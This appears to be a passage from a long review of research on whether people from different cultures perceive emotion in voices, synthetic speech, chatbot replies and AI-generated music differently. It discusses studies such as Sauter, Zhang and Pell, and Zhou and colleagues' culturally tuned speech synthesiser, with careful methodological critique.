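According to Elfenbein and Ambady's dialect theory, people everywhere express emotion in largely the same way, but each culture adds variations that its members learn, much as regions add accents to a language. In lens model terms, speakers and listeners weight vocal cues more similarly when they share a culture. For example, flat pitch is rather common in ordinary Russian speech, so a Russian listener may hear no emotion in a monotone that an English listener would take as a sign of mood.

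The main rival theory is that listeners try harder to understand people they identify with. Sauter (2013), in *The role of motivation and cultural dialects in the in-group advantage*, describes an experiment in which basketball players and non-players judged the faces of people they were told did or did not play basketball. Their accuracy depended partly on which group they thought the person belonged to.

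Sauter tested the two theories against each other with non-word sounds. She told 29 Dutch students that they would hear Dutch people in one block of recordings and foreigners in the other, but half the sounds in each block were Dutch and half were Namibian. The students recognised emotions better in the Dutch sounds, whether they believed the speaker was Dutch or foreign. In another experiment, 30 Dutch students also did better with Dutch than with Namibian sounds, even though they could not reliably tell where the speakers came from. They did equally well with Dutch and British sounds. Sauter acknowledges that motivation may still matter when group membership is more obvious, but it cannot explain an advantage among listeners who don't know where the speaker is from.

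Neiberg, Laukka and Elfenbein, in *Intra-, inter-, and cross-cultural classification of vocal affect*, trained a classifier to identify 11 emotions from acoustic measurements such as pitch and intensity. Its relative performance dropped by 26% when it worked across cultures. Because a classifier has no group loyalties, the recordings themselves must differ between cultures, as dialect theory predicts.

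A third possibility is that people find it easier to follow a language they know. Most experiments use pseudo-utterances, such as "I nestered the flugs", so that listeners cannot rely on the meaning of the words. Still, someone familiar with a language might more easily separate emotional changes in pitch from ordinary ones. Pell, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Speak or shout?* with 25 native speakers of Mandarin and 25 of Arabic. All lived in Montreal and had learned English at school, but neither group knew the other's language. After hearing full utterances, the Mandarin speakers recognised emotion no better in English than in Arabic. The in-group advantage also appears with non-word sounds, which is further evidence that it does not depend on understanding a language, although speakers' native language may affect how they make these sounds.

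Cultures have display rules, or norms about how openly to show emotion. Listeners who expect restraint might infer a strong feeling from a weak expression. In a study of faces by David Matsumoto and colleagues, Japanese participants did this, while Americans assumed that people with strong expressions felt less than they showed. In *Cultural differences in vocal expression analysis*, Zhang and Pell (2022) looked for the same pattern in voices and did not find it. Canadian and Chinese listeners both judged a speaker's feelings to be at least as intense as the expression, especially for high-arousal negative emotions. Display rules may still influence how people speak, which would make them one source of vocal dialects rather than an alternative explanation.

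### Balanced designs

Matsumoto also raised the most serious objection to research on the in-group advantage. If Dutch listeners do better with Dutch sounds than with Namibian ones, the Namibian recordings may just be less clear. To rule this out, researchers need a balanced design, in which both groups judge both sets of recordings. If H(A,B) is how accurately listeners from culture A judge speakers from culture B, then

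in-group advantage = ½ · [H(A,A) + H(B,B) − H(A,B) − H(B,A)]

Unusually clear recordings from B raise H(B,B) and H(A,B) by the same amount, so their effect cancels out. The effect of having unusually skilled listeners in one group also cancels out. Sauter's experiments with Dutch students were not balanced, but earlier research had compared the same Namibian sounds with British ones and found an advantage in both directions.

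Matsumoto wanted the expressions from the two cultures to be physically equivalent as well. Elfenbein and Ambady replied that this would remove the differences that cause the in-group advantage. A later study of faces, which Sauter summarises, supports their view. Canadians and Gabonese posed the same emotions with slightly different muscle movements, and the advantage was larger for emotions where the movements differed more. When the researchers made the expressions look identical, the advantage disappeared.

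Zhang and Pell used a balanced design for English and Mandarin, with 24 Canadian and 23 Chinese listeners. A listener's accuracy for anger, for example, was the share of angry recordings they called angry multiplied by the share of their "angry" answers that were right, which penalises answering "angry" to everything. Canadians scored 0.77 in English and 0.53 in Mandarin, while Chinese listeners scored 0.78 in Mandarin and 0.62 in English. The in-group advantage averages 0.20, which is large on a scale from 0 to 1.

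The study of Mandarin and Arabic produced a less clear result. Averaging the published scores for full utterances gives an in-group advantage of 0.11, but Pell and colleagues found that only the Chinese listeners did better in their own language. The Arab listeners scored about 0.56 in Mandarin, Arabic and English alike. They outscored the Chinese listeners by 0.15 in Arabic and by 0.19 in English, a second language for both groups, so their lead in Arabic may have come from being better at the task in general. The Chinese listeners led only in Mandarin, by 0.07. English is not a perfectly neutral baseline, since the Arab listeners rated their own English more highly, but the in-group advantage in this study seems to come mainly from the Chinese listeners.

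The average also hides a difference between emotions. Applying the formula to the published scores for each one gives:

| Emotion in tone of voice | In-group advantage, English and Mandarin (Zhang and Pell) | In-group advantage, Mandarin and Arabic (Pell and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Fear | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Anger | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Sadness | 0.11 | 0.05 |

In both studies, culture mattered most for happiness. Canadians scored 0.85 for strongly expressed happiness in English but 0.42 in Mandarin, and 0.56 and 0.23 for mild happiness. One reason may be that listeners need more than a second of speech to recognise happiness, compared with about 0.6 seconds for anger, and seem to rely on cues towards the end of an utterance, where the structure of the language matters more. These calculations have no margins of error, and the smaller differences in the table may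 be noise, but the difference for happiness is large and appears in two pairs of languages. If this holds more widely, raters from different cultures are more likely to disagree about whether a voice sounds cheerful than about whether it sounds angry.

The scores depend heavily on the choice of recordings. Chinese listeners in Montreal scored 0.62 for English in Zhang and Pell's study and about 0.37 in the more recent one, with the same five answers to choose from. Zhang and Pell had picked the recordings that native listeners recognised best, and native listeners had identified the emotion in the English ones 90% of the time. In the other study, native listeners' accuracy ranged from 64% to 80%. Each language was also represented by only four speakers in Zhang and Pell's study and two in the more recent one, so a speaker's personal habit could easily be mistaken for a cultural one.

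### Speakers differ more than cultures do

van Rijn and Larrouy-Maestri, in *Modelling individual and cross-cultural variation in the mapping of emotions to speech*, dealt with this problem by combining 24 collections of emotional speech. Together these contained 3,252 minutes of recordings by 432 speakers, most of them probably acting. The researchers knew which emotion each speaker intended, and tried to predict it from seven acoustic factors, including loudness, voice quality, pitch and tempo.

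For each of six emotions, their fullest model gives a recording a score:

score = b + Σₖ (gₖ + cₖ + sₖ + pₖ) · xₖ

Here xₖ is the recording's value on acoustic factor k, and b is a starting value that allows for some emotions being more common than others. The weight gₖ is the same for everyone, while cₖ, sₖ and pₖ adjust for the speaker's culture, sex and individual habits. If people everywhere get louder when angry, g for loudness and anger will be high. If Kenyan speakers do so less than others, their c will be negative. The score for neutral is always zero, and the model predicts whichever of the seven options scores highest.

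With only the shared weights, the model identified 40.8% of the intended emotions, averaged across the seven categories, compared with 14.3% for guessing. Adjusting for culture raised this to 48.6%. Country was slightly more informative than language, and combining the two, which separates American from Canadian English, worked better than either alone. Adding sex and individual speaker raised accuracy to 69.8%. The researchers did not report separate accuracy figures for sex and speaker, but individual habits contributed more to the predictions than sex did, and more than culture for every emotion except surprise.

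These percentages overstate how well the model would do with new voices, because they come from the recordings used to fit it. A model with 42 adjustable weights for each speaker (seven factors for each of six emotions) will fit those speakers better even if some of the weights capture noise. The researchers reduced this problem by pulling extreme estimates towards the average and by comparing models with a measure that penalises complexity, and the fullest model still scored best. But when they tested a model on new speakers, accuracy was only 22.7%. That is above chance, so some of the code is shared. Listeners in experiments do far better, though, so the seven factors evidently leave out much of what people hear.

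Shared weights account for only 20–25% of the model's predictions, but this does not mean that three quarters of vocal emotion is learned. The researchers added up the sizes of all the terms in a prediction, ignoring plus and minus signs, and calculated each source's share of the total. A shared term of +2 and a cultural term of −1 would count as 67% and 33%, even though the cultural term partly cancels the shared one.

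Culture is also hard to separate from recording conditions. Each collection usually came from one country and one language, with its own microphones, instructions and actors. A model that grouped speakers by collection predicted emotions better than one that grouped them by culture. Some of the 7.8 points gained by adding culture may reflect differences between recording projects.

Despite these differences, the speakers' intended emotion was still recognisable in the acoustics. On average, one culture's expression of anger resembled other cultures' anger more than it resembled their fear or happiness. Sadness had the most distinctive acoustic profile, while fear, happiness and surprise were similar to each other. This may be another reason why listeners in the experiments recognised sadness across cultures relatively well, but not happiness.

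This evidence is about how people speak. It suggests that raters from one culture grow up hearing many ways to sound angry or pleased, but it doesn't show how much those raters differ when they judge the same voice.

### Categories or broad feelings?

In music, the evidence was stronger for shared arousal than for shared valence, but speech may work differently. *The Primacy of Categories in the Recognition of 12 Emotions* (Cowen et al., 2019) compared how listeners in the United States and India judged speech prosody. The two groups agreed on at least 12 kinds of emotion, and they agreed more closely about categories such as anger than about broader features such as valence.

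Listeners from different cultures agree more about which emotion a voice expresses than about its valence (how pleasant it is) or arousal (how activated it is). This is hard to reconcile with the view that listeners perceive valence and arousal first and work out the emotion from them, because agreement about valence and arousal should then be at least as high. Perhaps people can agree that a voice is angry and still differ about how unpleasant anger is. A developer who asks raters to score a voice for pleasantness could then find a cultural difference that would not appear if the same raters chose between "angry" and "afraid".

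The finding does not settle the dispute, because two countries are a small sample and many Indians hear a good deal of English. It also does not conflict with the in-group advantage, because listeners in two countries can rank a set of recordings in much the same order while one group makes more mistakes.

### Laughs, sobs and shouts

Forming words limits how freely speakers can use their voices to express emotion, so Pell and colleagues expected listeners to recognise emotions faster and more consistently from non-word sounds, such as sobs and shouts, than from speech. They played both kinds of recording in fragments of 200, 400, 500 and 600 milliseconds, and then in full. A listener's recognition point was the shortest fragment at which they chose the right emotion and did not change their answer later.

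On average, listeners needed to hear 417 milliseconds of a non-word sound to recognise the emotion, but 765 milliseconds of speech in their own language. They were more accurate with complete non-word sounds than with speech (0.69 against 0.59), although the difference was significant only for the Arab group. For shouts of anger, hearing more than the first 200 milliseconds helped little.

The comparison was somewhat uneven because Pell and colleagues selected non-word sounds that earlier listeners had identified at more than five times the rate expected by chance, but accepted speech identified at three times chance. This may explain at least some of the difference in accuracy, and clearer recordings are also likely to be recognised sooner.

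Chinese and Arab listeners did not differ reliably in accuracy or overall speed, even though the sounds were made by French Canadian, Portuguese and British people, who were foreign to both groups. They recognised laughter about equally well (0.56 and 0.57), but for happy Mandarin speech the Chinese listeners scored 0.61 and the Arab listeners 0.31. A laugh seems to convey happiness across cultures much more dependably than a happy tone of voice.

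Both groups did worse with sounds of pleasure or contentment, such as "mmm", which they labelled neutral rather than happy about half the time. This may be because "happiness" was the only positive answer option, and contentment is not quite the same thing. In *Cross-cultural decoding of positive and negative non-linguistic emotion vocalizations*, listeners had more options and recognised several positive emotions besides happiness, but had trouble with guilt and shame. Nobody in that study judged voices from their own culture, so it cannot show whether guilt and shame sound different across cultures or are just hard to recognise in wordless sounds.

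Non-word sounds also have dialects, as Sauter's Dutch and Namibian recordings demonstrate. In *Recognition of emotions in German laughter across cultures*, listeners in Poland and the UK were on average 6% more accurate than listeners in India and Hong Kong. The design was not balanced, because all the laughter was German, so the Polish and British listeners may have been better at the task in general. Still, the direction of the difference fits the pattern of lower accuracy with greater cultural distance.

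### Confident, honest and dominant voices

People rating a synthetic voice may care more about whether it sounds certain or sincere than about whether it sounds angry. In *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker*, Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues (2021) studied both judgments without using actors. They took recordings of meaningless words and randomly varied the pitch, loudness and speed from moment to moment. Twenty French speakers each heard 880 pairs of recordings and chose the one in each pair that sounded more certain. In a separate session, they chose the one that sounded more dishonest. The researchers then subtracted the average features of the rejected recordings from those of the chosen ones to find which patterns of pitch, loudness and speed listeners associated with certainty and dishonesty.

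Listeners judged certainty and honesty from nearly the same pattern. Voices sounded certain and honest if their pitch fell towards the end, each syllable started loudly, and the speech was fast. Rising pitch and slower speech made them sound doubtful or deceitful. Average pitch had no reliable effect. Goupil and colleagues suggest that the pattern reflects mental effort, because people who are unsure of an answer, or making one up, have to work harder to speak. If so, listeners would not need to learn it as a convention.

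To test this, they applied the French listeners' patterns to recordings of eight meaningless words from the first experiment and asked 22 English and 21 Spanish speakers, none of whom had been exposed to French, to rate how certain the voices sounded. Both groups gave much the same ratings as French listeners, with no sign of an in-group advantage. This is good evidence that speakers of three European languages share the cue, but not that it is universal. All three languages are Indo-European, and their statements normally end on a falling pitch. The researchers say the important cases still to test are tonal languages and dialects in which statements often rise. They also tested a mixed group of 12 people, including speakers of Japanese and Mandarin, but it was too small to support firm conclusions about any one language. The experiment tested only French patterns on foreign listeners, not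 the reverse.

They did not test honesty across languages, and even among French speakers, judgments of honesty were less consistent than judgments of certainty. When listeners believed that the speakers were answering questions of varying difficulty, 17 out of 20 rated the "reliable" pattern as more certain, and none rated it as less certain. When a different group of 20 believed that the speakers were bluffing at poker, eight heard the unreliable pattern as lying, seven heard the reliable pattern as lying because it sounded confident, and five did not distinguish between the two. People from the same culture can therefore hear the same confidence in a voice and draw opposite conclusions about the speaker's sincerity.

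Individual listeners were not fully consistent either. When the researchers secretly repeated some pairs, people made the same choice 70% of the time for certainty and 66% for honesty, compared with 50% by chance. They also had little idea which cues they were using. When asked, they disagreed on whether a confident speaker's pitch rises or falls, even though this affected their ratings. If a developer asks raters why a voice sounds insincere, their answers may have little to do with the cues they used.

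Bryant (2022), in *Vocal communication across cultures*, reviews evidence that people associate lower voices with strength and dominance. Speakers in Canada, Cuba and Poland all lowered their pitch when asked to sound bigger. Tsimane' men, but not women, thought American speakers would be better fighters when their voices were artificially lowered. Yet pitch is at best weakly related to a speaker's actual strength, so listeners in different cultures can agree on a cue that is not very accurate.

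### Tone against words and faces

Outside the laboratory, tone of voice nearly always comes with words, and the two can conflict, as when someone says "I'm fine" in a miserable tone. Ishii, Reyes and Kitayama (2003), in *Spontaneous Attention to Word Content Versus Emotional Tone*, asked people to judge either a word's meaning or its tone of voice while ignoring the other. Americans found it harder to ignore the meaning, and Japanese participants found it harder to ignore the tone. Bilingual Filipinos also found tone harder to ignore, in both Tagalog and English, so the language they heard cannot alone explain why they differed from the Americans.

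Tanaka and colleagues (2010), in *I Feel Your Voice*, found that when a voice and a face expressed conflicting emotions, Japanese participants gave more weight to the voice than Dutch participants did.

Differences in how much people rely on words or tone could matter even if everyone recognised every tone correctly. If a voice assistant reads a warm condolence in a flat voice, a rater who relies mainly on the words may find it kind, while one who relies mainly on the tone may find it cold. The raters would be reading the emotion differently, and the developer could miss this by testing the words and the voice separately.

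### Sorting the vocal cues

The table covers the cues with at least some cross-cultural evidence. "Partly shared" means that outsiders do better than chance but insiders do better still.

| Cue | Status | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shouts, screams, sobs and laughs as signs of anger, fear, sadness and amusement | Shared, with a smaller learned component | Strong for recognition across cultures; moderate for the size of the in-group advantage |
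| Anger and sadness in tone of voice | Partly shared, mostly shared | Fairly strong; many studies, but often with acted speech |
| Happiness in tone of voice | Partly shared, with a large learned component | Moderate; two balanced comparisons with few speakers |
| Falling pitch, early loudness and faster speech as signs of certainty | Shared among speakers of French, English and Spanish | Moderate; one careful study, with tonal languages largely untested |
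| The same pattern as a sign of honesty | Unknown across cultures; depends on context | Weak |
| Low pitch as a sign of dominance | Probably shared | Moderate; mostly Western samples |
| The weight given to tone against words or faces | Learned | Moderate; few cultures compared |

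## Do people from different cultures read AI-made speech, music and text differently?

Almost all the evidence so far concerns music and speech made by people. A speech synthesiser learns its emotional cues from recordings, so if all the speakers come from one country, it will probably reproduce that country's vocal dialect. It may also exaggerate some cues and lose others. Only a few studies have presented AI outputs to people from several cultures, and most are small or measured only something close to perceived emotion.

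### Tuning a synthetic voice

Many emotional speech synthesisers accept a label such as "sad" and produce something like an average of the sad speech in their training data. Zhou, Atmaja and Sakti (2026), in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, built one that instead accepts a number for arousal and another for valence, and let listeners choose both. They trained it on nine hours of American English spoken by women. The listeners were ten Chinese, ten Indonesian and ten Japanese people.

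Each listener tuned seven states, including anger, happiness, confusion and sleepiness. For "sad", say, the synthesiser produced several versions of a sentence with different settings, and the listener picked whichever best matched the label. The program kept the chosen settings and filled the rest of the next batch with variations on them:

new setting = weighted average of the chosen settings + random shift

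Suppose a listener chose two versions, with arousal at 0.3 and 0.4. The program averages them using random weights. If the weights were equal, the average would be 0.35. The program then moves the average up or down at random by as much as 0.20. It does the same for valence. The largest possible shift shrinks by 10% each round, down to a minimum of 0.05, so the search gradually narrows. But listeners usually stopped within three rounds, when the largest shift was still above 0.16, so their final settings were fairly rough choices.

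Most of these settings differed from the averages for the American recordings. Japanese listeners tended to choose lower arousal for negative emotions and stronger expression for positive ones. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as a preference for restraint, though choosing stronger happiness does not obviously fit. Chinese listeners' settings covered a narrow range of arousal and a wide range of valence. Indonesian listeners agreed with each other most closely.

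The researchers then ran three blind tests:

| Comparison | Listeners | Preference for the tuned or own-culture version | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A listener's own settings against the US-based baseline | 15 people who had done the tuning | 76% | 50% |
| The average settings for a culture against the US-based baseline | 15 new people | Chinese 64.8%, Indonesian 69.8%, Japanese 65.6% | 50% |
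| The average settings for the listener's own culture against those for the other two | Chinese, Indonesian and Japanese listeners | Chinese 65%, Indonesian 70%, Japanese 67% | 33% |

The 76% is the most impressive figure but the weakest evidence about culture. A Japanese participant may prefer her own settings because of her culture, because she has her own idea of what anger sounds like, or because almost anyone would prefer settings chosen by ear to the baseline.

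The baseline is also a problem for the second test, because no American listener chose it. A speech-emotion model estimated the arousal and valence of the American recordings, and the researchers averaged its estimates for each emotion. If those estimates were poor, American listeners might have rejected the baseline too. It would have helped to ask Americans to tune the voice in the same way, and to test the average of all 30 listeners' settings against the baseline. If that average had also won about two thirds of the time, there would be no reason to attribute the result to culture.

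The third test isolates culture best. People made all three sets of settings using the same procedure on the same voice, so the machine's estimates did not affect the results. Each group chose its own culture's settings about twice as often as expected by chance. As in the balanced designs used with human voices, settings that simply sounded better would have appealed to every group.

The evidence is still limited. One or two unusual people can noticeably shift an average taken over ten people. If any of the judges had also done the tuning, the average they preferred included their own choices. The second test had only five new listeners per culture if the researchers split them evenly. Even if all five in a group had leaned towards their own culture's settings, chance alone would produce that result one time in 32.

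The listeners were also matching a voice to an emotion word, so people who understood the word differently would have chosen different settings even if they heard the voice identically. Some may have picked the way they thought a sad person ought to sound, which would be a difference in norms. Listeners who share a language also often disagree. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 66.4% of individual judgements of acted Italian speech matched the emotion the speaker was asked to express.

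Accent may also affect these judgements, since all the listeners heard American English. *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* (2026) reports 15,360 ratings by 320 native speakers of English and Japanese under four sets of instructions. Both the instructions and the choice of raters mattered. The ratings concern naturalness, but a listener who finds an accent unnatural could easily find the emotion unnatural too.

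### Empathic assistants and ordinary apps

For chatbots and assistants, the most informative comparison comes from translating a questionnaire. *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale* (Schmidmaier, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a Chinese version of ten items such as "The system expressed emotions" and "I trusted the system". People answer each item on a slider from 0 to 100.

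The researchers checked the translation by showing each of 200 people in mainland China one of four animated videos and comparing their answers with those of 200 people who had watched the English versions. Two videos feature assistants designed to seem empathic, one a robot that keeps someone company during a game and the other a voice assistant at work. The other two feature a game app and an office app with no such behaviour.

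| Video | Median score, English version | Median score, Chinese version | Chinese score predicted by a compressed scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game robot (empathic) | 81 | 74 | 76 |
| Work assistant (empathic) | 70 | 76 | 73 |
| Game app (not empathic) | 35 | 60 | 63 |
| Office app (not empathic) | 14 | 58 | 57 |

The groups gave similar scores to the empathic assistants, but the Chinese participants scored the ordinary apps far higher. The gap was widest on the six items about emotional responsiveness, where the office app's median was 7 in English and 60 in Chinese. The published test statistic implies that if one participant were picked at random from each group, the Chinese participant would score the office app higher on these items about nine times in ten.

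This result could mean that Chinese users see empathy in software where others see none, or only that they avoid the bottom of the scale. Schmidmaier and colleagues cite a finding that Chinese respondents reject statements less strongly than British respondents do, but endorse them just as strongly. People strongly reject statements that an unempathic app shows empathy, but not the same statements about an empathic assistant. Weaker rejection alone would therefore raise the apps' scores and leave the assistants' scores roughly unchanged.

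A straight line fitted to the four pairs of medians shows how well scale use could account for the results:

Chinese score ≈ 53 + 0.29 × English-version score

This reproduces all four Chinese medians to within about three points. It barely changes scores in the mid-70s, where the empathic assistants fall, so the apparent agreement about them could also come from scale use. Four medians are too few to test a line well, and a genuine difference in perception could produce the same line, but the medians can be explained without one.

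The statistical checks on the translation cannot settle this. They indicate that the items relate to each other in much the same way in both languages, which is good evidence that the two versions measure similar things. But all ten items are positively worded, so a reluctance to give low scores would raise all of them together. In the checks, this would look like more perceived empathy.

Recruitment is another possible cause. The English-version participants came from Prolific and the Chinese ones from another company, dataSpring, and such panels vary in how carefully their members answer. But careless answers spread evenly over the scale would pull medians towards 50, and the Chinese medians for both apps are higher than that, so carelessness could explain them only if careless participants also tended to agree.

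The comparison group also included several cultures. Its 200 members lived in 20 countries, and 167 were in the European Economic Area, so many presumably watched the videos in a second language. The Chinese participants heard a different soundtrack, with Mandarin voices from a speech generator.

Schmidmaier and colleagues also offer a cultural explanation. They suggest that the absence of empathy is more ambiguous than its presence, so people rely more on their own expectations when they judge it. They cite research suggesting that empathy in China depends more on context and nonverbal cues and less on putting feelings into words. A Chinese participant might therefore see practical help from an office app as considerate. If this explanation is right, the gap for the apps should remain when researchers recruit both groups in the same way and correct for differences in how they use the rating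 scale, and there should still be no gap for the assistants. The current evidence that the groups agree about the assistants is weak, because in five of the six comparisons the data were only about twice as likely if the groups did not differ as if they did.

Both groups scored the assistants higher than the apps. If a developer had asked people which of the two was more empathic, most people in both groups might well have picked the assistant, and the preference data would have shown little difference between the groups. This is an inference, because each participant watched only one video.

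### Labels for described events

In much of the research on culture and emotion in text, researchers describe an event and ask people which emotion goes with it, rather than showing them AI replies. The answers depend on customs, such as whether it is shameful to leave no tip, and are weak evidence of how people judge the tone of a reply.

*CULEMO* (Belay, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) asked people in the United States, Mexico, Germany, the United Arab Emirates, Ethiopia and India how they would feel in 400 situations. At least five people per country labelled each situation as joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt or neutral, and the majority label became that country's answer. For leaving no tip, the answer was "guilt" in four of the countries and "neutral" in Germany and the Emirates. Any two countries' answers matched for between 29% and 55% of the situations.

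These percentages are hard to interpret because some countries used "neutral" much more than others. Germany used it for 87% of the situations and the Emirates for 58%. At those rates, the two countries would agree on 50% to 53% of the situations even if their labels were unrelated. They agreed on 55%, which tied for the highest figure in the study.

The German answers look odd in other ways. In five countries, people labelled getting into medical school as "joy", but the German label was "neutral". Germans probably do feel something when this happens, so these raters may have set a high threshold for calling something an emotion, or not given the task much thought.

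Majority voting can also enlarge small differences. Suppose 60% of people in one country and 40% in another would call a situation neutral. Panels of five would have a neutral majority 68% of the time in the first country and 32% in the second, so the gap would grow from 20 percentage points to 36.

Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026), in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, describe several labelling habits that can cause such gaps, though they studied English texts and did not compare cultures. Some raters applied more labels than others to the same texts, and raters differed in how they separated similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance. Missing answers could also look like disagreement. One of three people who labelled passages from *The Old Man and the Sea* gave an emotion for only 184 of the 1,677 passages. That person's measured agreement with the other two was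 about five times higher on those passages than on the whole book.

They also separated disagreement about whether an emotion is present from disagreement about how strong it is. Raters disagreed much more about whether fear was present than about whether anger was, but disagreement about strength was similar for all the emotions. Asking raters in several countries both questions could show whether the Germans in CULEMO perceived weaker emotions or were just stricter about naming them.

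For *Tears or Cheers?*, Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked native speakers of seven languages to label situations whose emotional meaning depends on culture. For example, white lanterns suggest mourning in East Asia but may look tranquil or festive to people elsewhere. The researchers had three language models predict the emotion in each language and discarded situations for which the predictions were the same in all seven. They eventually kept 1,166 text scenarios from about 42,000 candidates. Because they selected for cultural differences, the collection cannot show how common such differences are. The final labels came from people, but selecting with models may have favoured well-known or stereotyped differences and missed those that people rarely write about.

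Both collections also leave out most of what a rater of AI replies has to judge. The researchers avoided emotional wording so that readers would have to infer the emotion from the situation. A rater comparing two condolence messages already knows the situation is sad, and has to decide whether the wording is warm, cold or gushing.

The event labels may still help explain disagreement about which emotion a reply should address. In CULEMO, having one's marriage arranged without any say was labelled "anger" in the United States and the Emirates but "neutral" in the other four countries. A chatbot that responded with outrage on the user's behalf might seem supportive to some raters and baffling to others, even if they all recognised the outrage.

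Language models told to answer as people from different countries are a poor substitute for human raters. Turdubaeva and Lee (2026), in *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution*, had six models label 5,250 events in the role of people from each of 15 countries. Accuracy changed little with the role and depended more on where the event came from. A developer who used such simulated raters might wrongly conclude that cultures hardly differ, because the models gave similar answers in every role.

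### Emoji, exclamation marks and apologies

Developers can easily change how often a chatbot uses emoji or exclamation marks and how it apologises, but there is very little research on how people in different cultures read these features.

Emoji have received the most attention. PsyPost's *Mental health chatbots face a cultural divide over emoji use* describes a study in which Zinan Darren Yang, Weijia Shi and Yan Liu showed 394 people in the United States and 401 in China simulated conversations about mental health with ChatGPT. Some of the replies contained emoji and others were plain text. If the two groups reacted differently, it could be because they read the emoji differently or because they have different norms for using them.

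Research on companies' messages fits a difference in norms better. According to Peking University HSBC Business School, two experiments in China and one in the United States tested emoji in replies to incidents involving a company. In China, emoji reduced people's anger and made the company seem warmer and more competent. Americans often found them unprofessional, especially from a chief executive. People who call an emoji unprofessional are objecting to its use, and may well recognise the friendliness behind it. But these messages came from companies and executives, and people may hold a chatbot to different standards. Yu (2023) found in three experiments that emoji made a chatbot seem warmer but not necessarily more competent, though it reported no comparison of cultures.

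*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compares rote, explanatory and empathic apologies from a chatbot that has shown bias, got a fact wrong or made something up. It considers individual differences such as familiarity with AI and the tendency to see chatbots as human. No published experiment seems to have tested whether people from different cultures read a chatbot's apologies or exclamation marks differently. A claim that Germans find a chatbot's exclamation marks insincere, for example, relies on anecdote or on research about human writing.

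### AI-made music

Only one cross-cultural listening test of AI-made music seems to exist, and its prompts were tastes rather than emotions. In *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste–sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026), Spanio, Zampini and colleagues used the text-to-music model MusicGen, with extra training to express tastes, to generate 100 clips from the prompts "sweet", "sour", "bitter" and "salty". In Argentina, Italy and Japan, 361 people rated clips for the four tastes, heat and cold, and six emotions (happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise).

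Japanese participants' ratings averaged 2.69 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.98 in Argentina and 1.97 in Italy. They also used the ends of the scale about half as often. The overall difference between countries disappeared when Spanio and colleagues adjusted each person's ratings for that person's own average and spread. They attribute much of the apparent cultural difference to how people used the scale.

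Like the corrections for Helen's scores, though, this one would have removed a real difference if Japanese listeners had heard more emotion in every clip. The Japanese ratings were higher for both pleasant and unpleasant emotions, which is a better reason to suspect that the groups used the rating scale differently. It is hard to see why the same clips would sound both happier and more disgusting to one group.

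The correction preserves differences in the pattern of ratings, and some remained. Listeners in all three countries associated the "sweet" clips with happiness. Listeners in Japan associated the "sour" clips with anger, disgust and fear more strongly than listeners in the other two countries did, and those in Japan and Italy associated the "bitter" clips mainly with sadness. These differences were small, as the country-specific patterns each accounted for only 2% to 3% of the variation that the other factors in the analysis left unexplained.

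Roughness again appears to be a shared cue with a partly learned meaning. In every country, rougher clips sounded less sweet. But Italians tended to hear them as sour and Argentines as bitter, while Japanese ratings of both tastes rose with roughness. The participants answered in their own languages, so some of this variation may come from what their words for "sour" and "bitter" cover. The groups also differed in age, averaging 27 in Japan and 42 in Argentina.

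Individual listeners agreed very little about the taste of a clip. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they ranged from 0.10 in Italy to 0.19 in Argentina. Listeners' ratings matched the taste requested in the prompt for 39 of the 100 clips, compared with 25 expected by chance. For "bitter", they matched for two of the 25 clips. Listeners can rely more on learned associations when clips are this ambiguous, so clearer clips might produce smaller differences between countries.

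Participants also compared clips from the specially trained model with clips from the original, which is the part of the study most like collecting preference data. Argentines and Italians slightly preferred the trained model, while the Japanese had no preference. The earlier validation had used Italian listeners, so it could not show whether listeners elsewhere would notice the improvement.

A much larger study of human-made music found closer agreement. In *Cultural invariance in music-evoked emotions*, Yurdum, Simson and colleagues (2026) asked 124,394 people in 189 countries how excerpts made them feel. Some excerpts came from popular Western songs and others from traditional songs, mostly of small-scale societies. The researchers averaged each song's ratings within each country, then correlated the averages between the 19 countries with enough listeners. For popular songs, the median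 correlation was 0.93 for arousal and 0.70 for valence. For traditional songs, it was above 0.9 for both.

They also report that ratings varied 10 to 33 times as much among listeners within a country as between countries. This is not strong evidence that culture hardly matters, because the calculation uses only one number per country, for how high its listeners' ratings were across all the songs. If Brazilians found one song pleasant and another unpleasant, and Koreans felt the opposite, the two countries could still have the same number. The ratios therefore describe the kind of overall difference that Spanio and colleagues' correction removes. The correlations are better evidence about particular songs, and they are consistent with some disagreement about how pleasant a pop song is.

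All of these listeners took part in English and reported the emotion they felt, so the results may not apply to the emotion people perceive in music or to people who speak no English. MusicGen's training data are mostly Western, so its output probably resembles the popular songs more than the traditional ones, and valence ratings differed more between countries for the popular songs. Nobody seems to have tested whether a song that a model generates from the prompt "sad" sounds sad to listeners in different cultures.

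## Do cultures differ in the emotion they want from an AI?

Even if people everywhere agreed that a chatbot's reply was cheerful, a developer wouldn't know whether they wanted it to be. *Perception and Evaluation of 23 Positive Emotions*, a comparison of Hong Kong and the Netherlands, distinguishes how pleasant and activated an emotion seems from how society regards it. It mentions anger, which people tend to accept in individualistic cultures because it asserts independence, and to reject in collectivistic ones because it disturbs social harmony.

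Such disagreements are norm differences. Helen's disagreement with Rosa is one if she sees as much sympathy as Rosa does but wants less of it. Researchers have mostly studied whether cultures differ in this way by asking people how they would like to feel, or what they would want from a hypothetical AI. There is much less evidence about which real replies people choose.

### Calm or excited?

The psychologist Jeanne Tsai uses the term ideal affect for the emotional states that people value and would like to feel. On her questionnaire, people rate how often they feel excited, calm, dull and so on in a typical week, and how often they would ideally like to, from 1 (never) to 5 (all the time).

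In Tsai's early studies, European Americans valued excitement more, and calm less, than Hong Kong Chinese did. Tsai, Miao and colleagues (2007) attributed such differences to people's goals in dealing with others. On this theory, excitement suits people who want to influence others because it helps them act, while calm suits people who want to adjust to others because it lets them pause and take in their surroundings.

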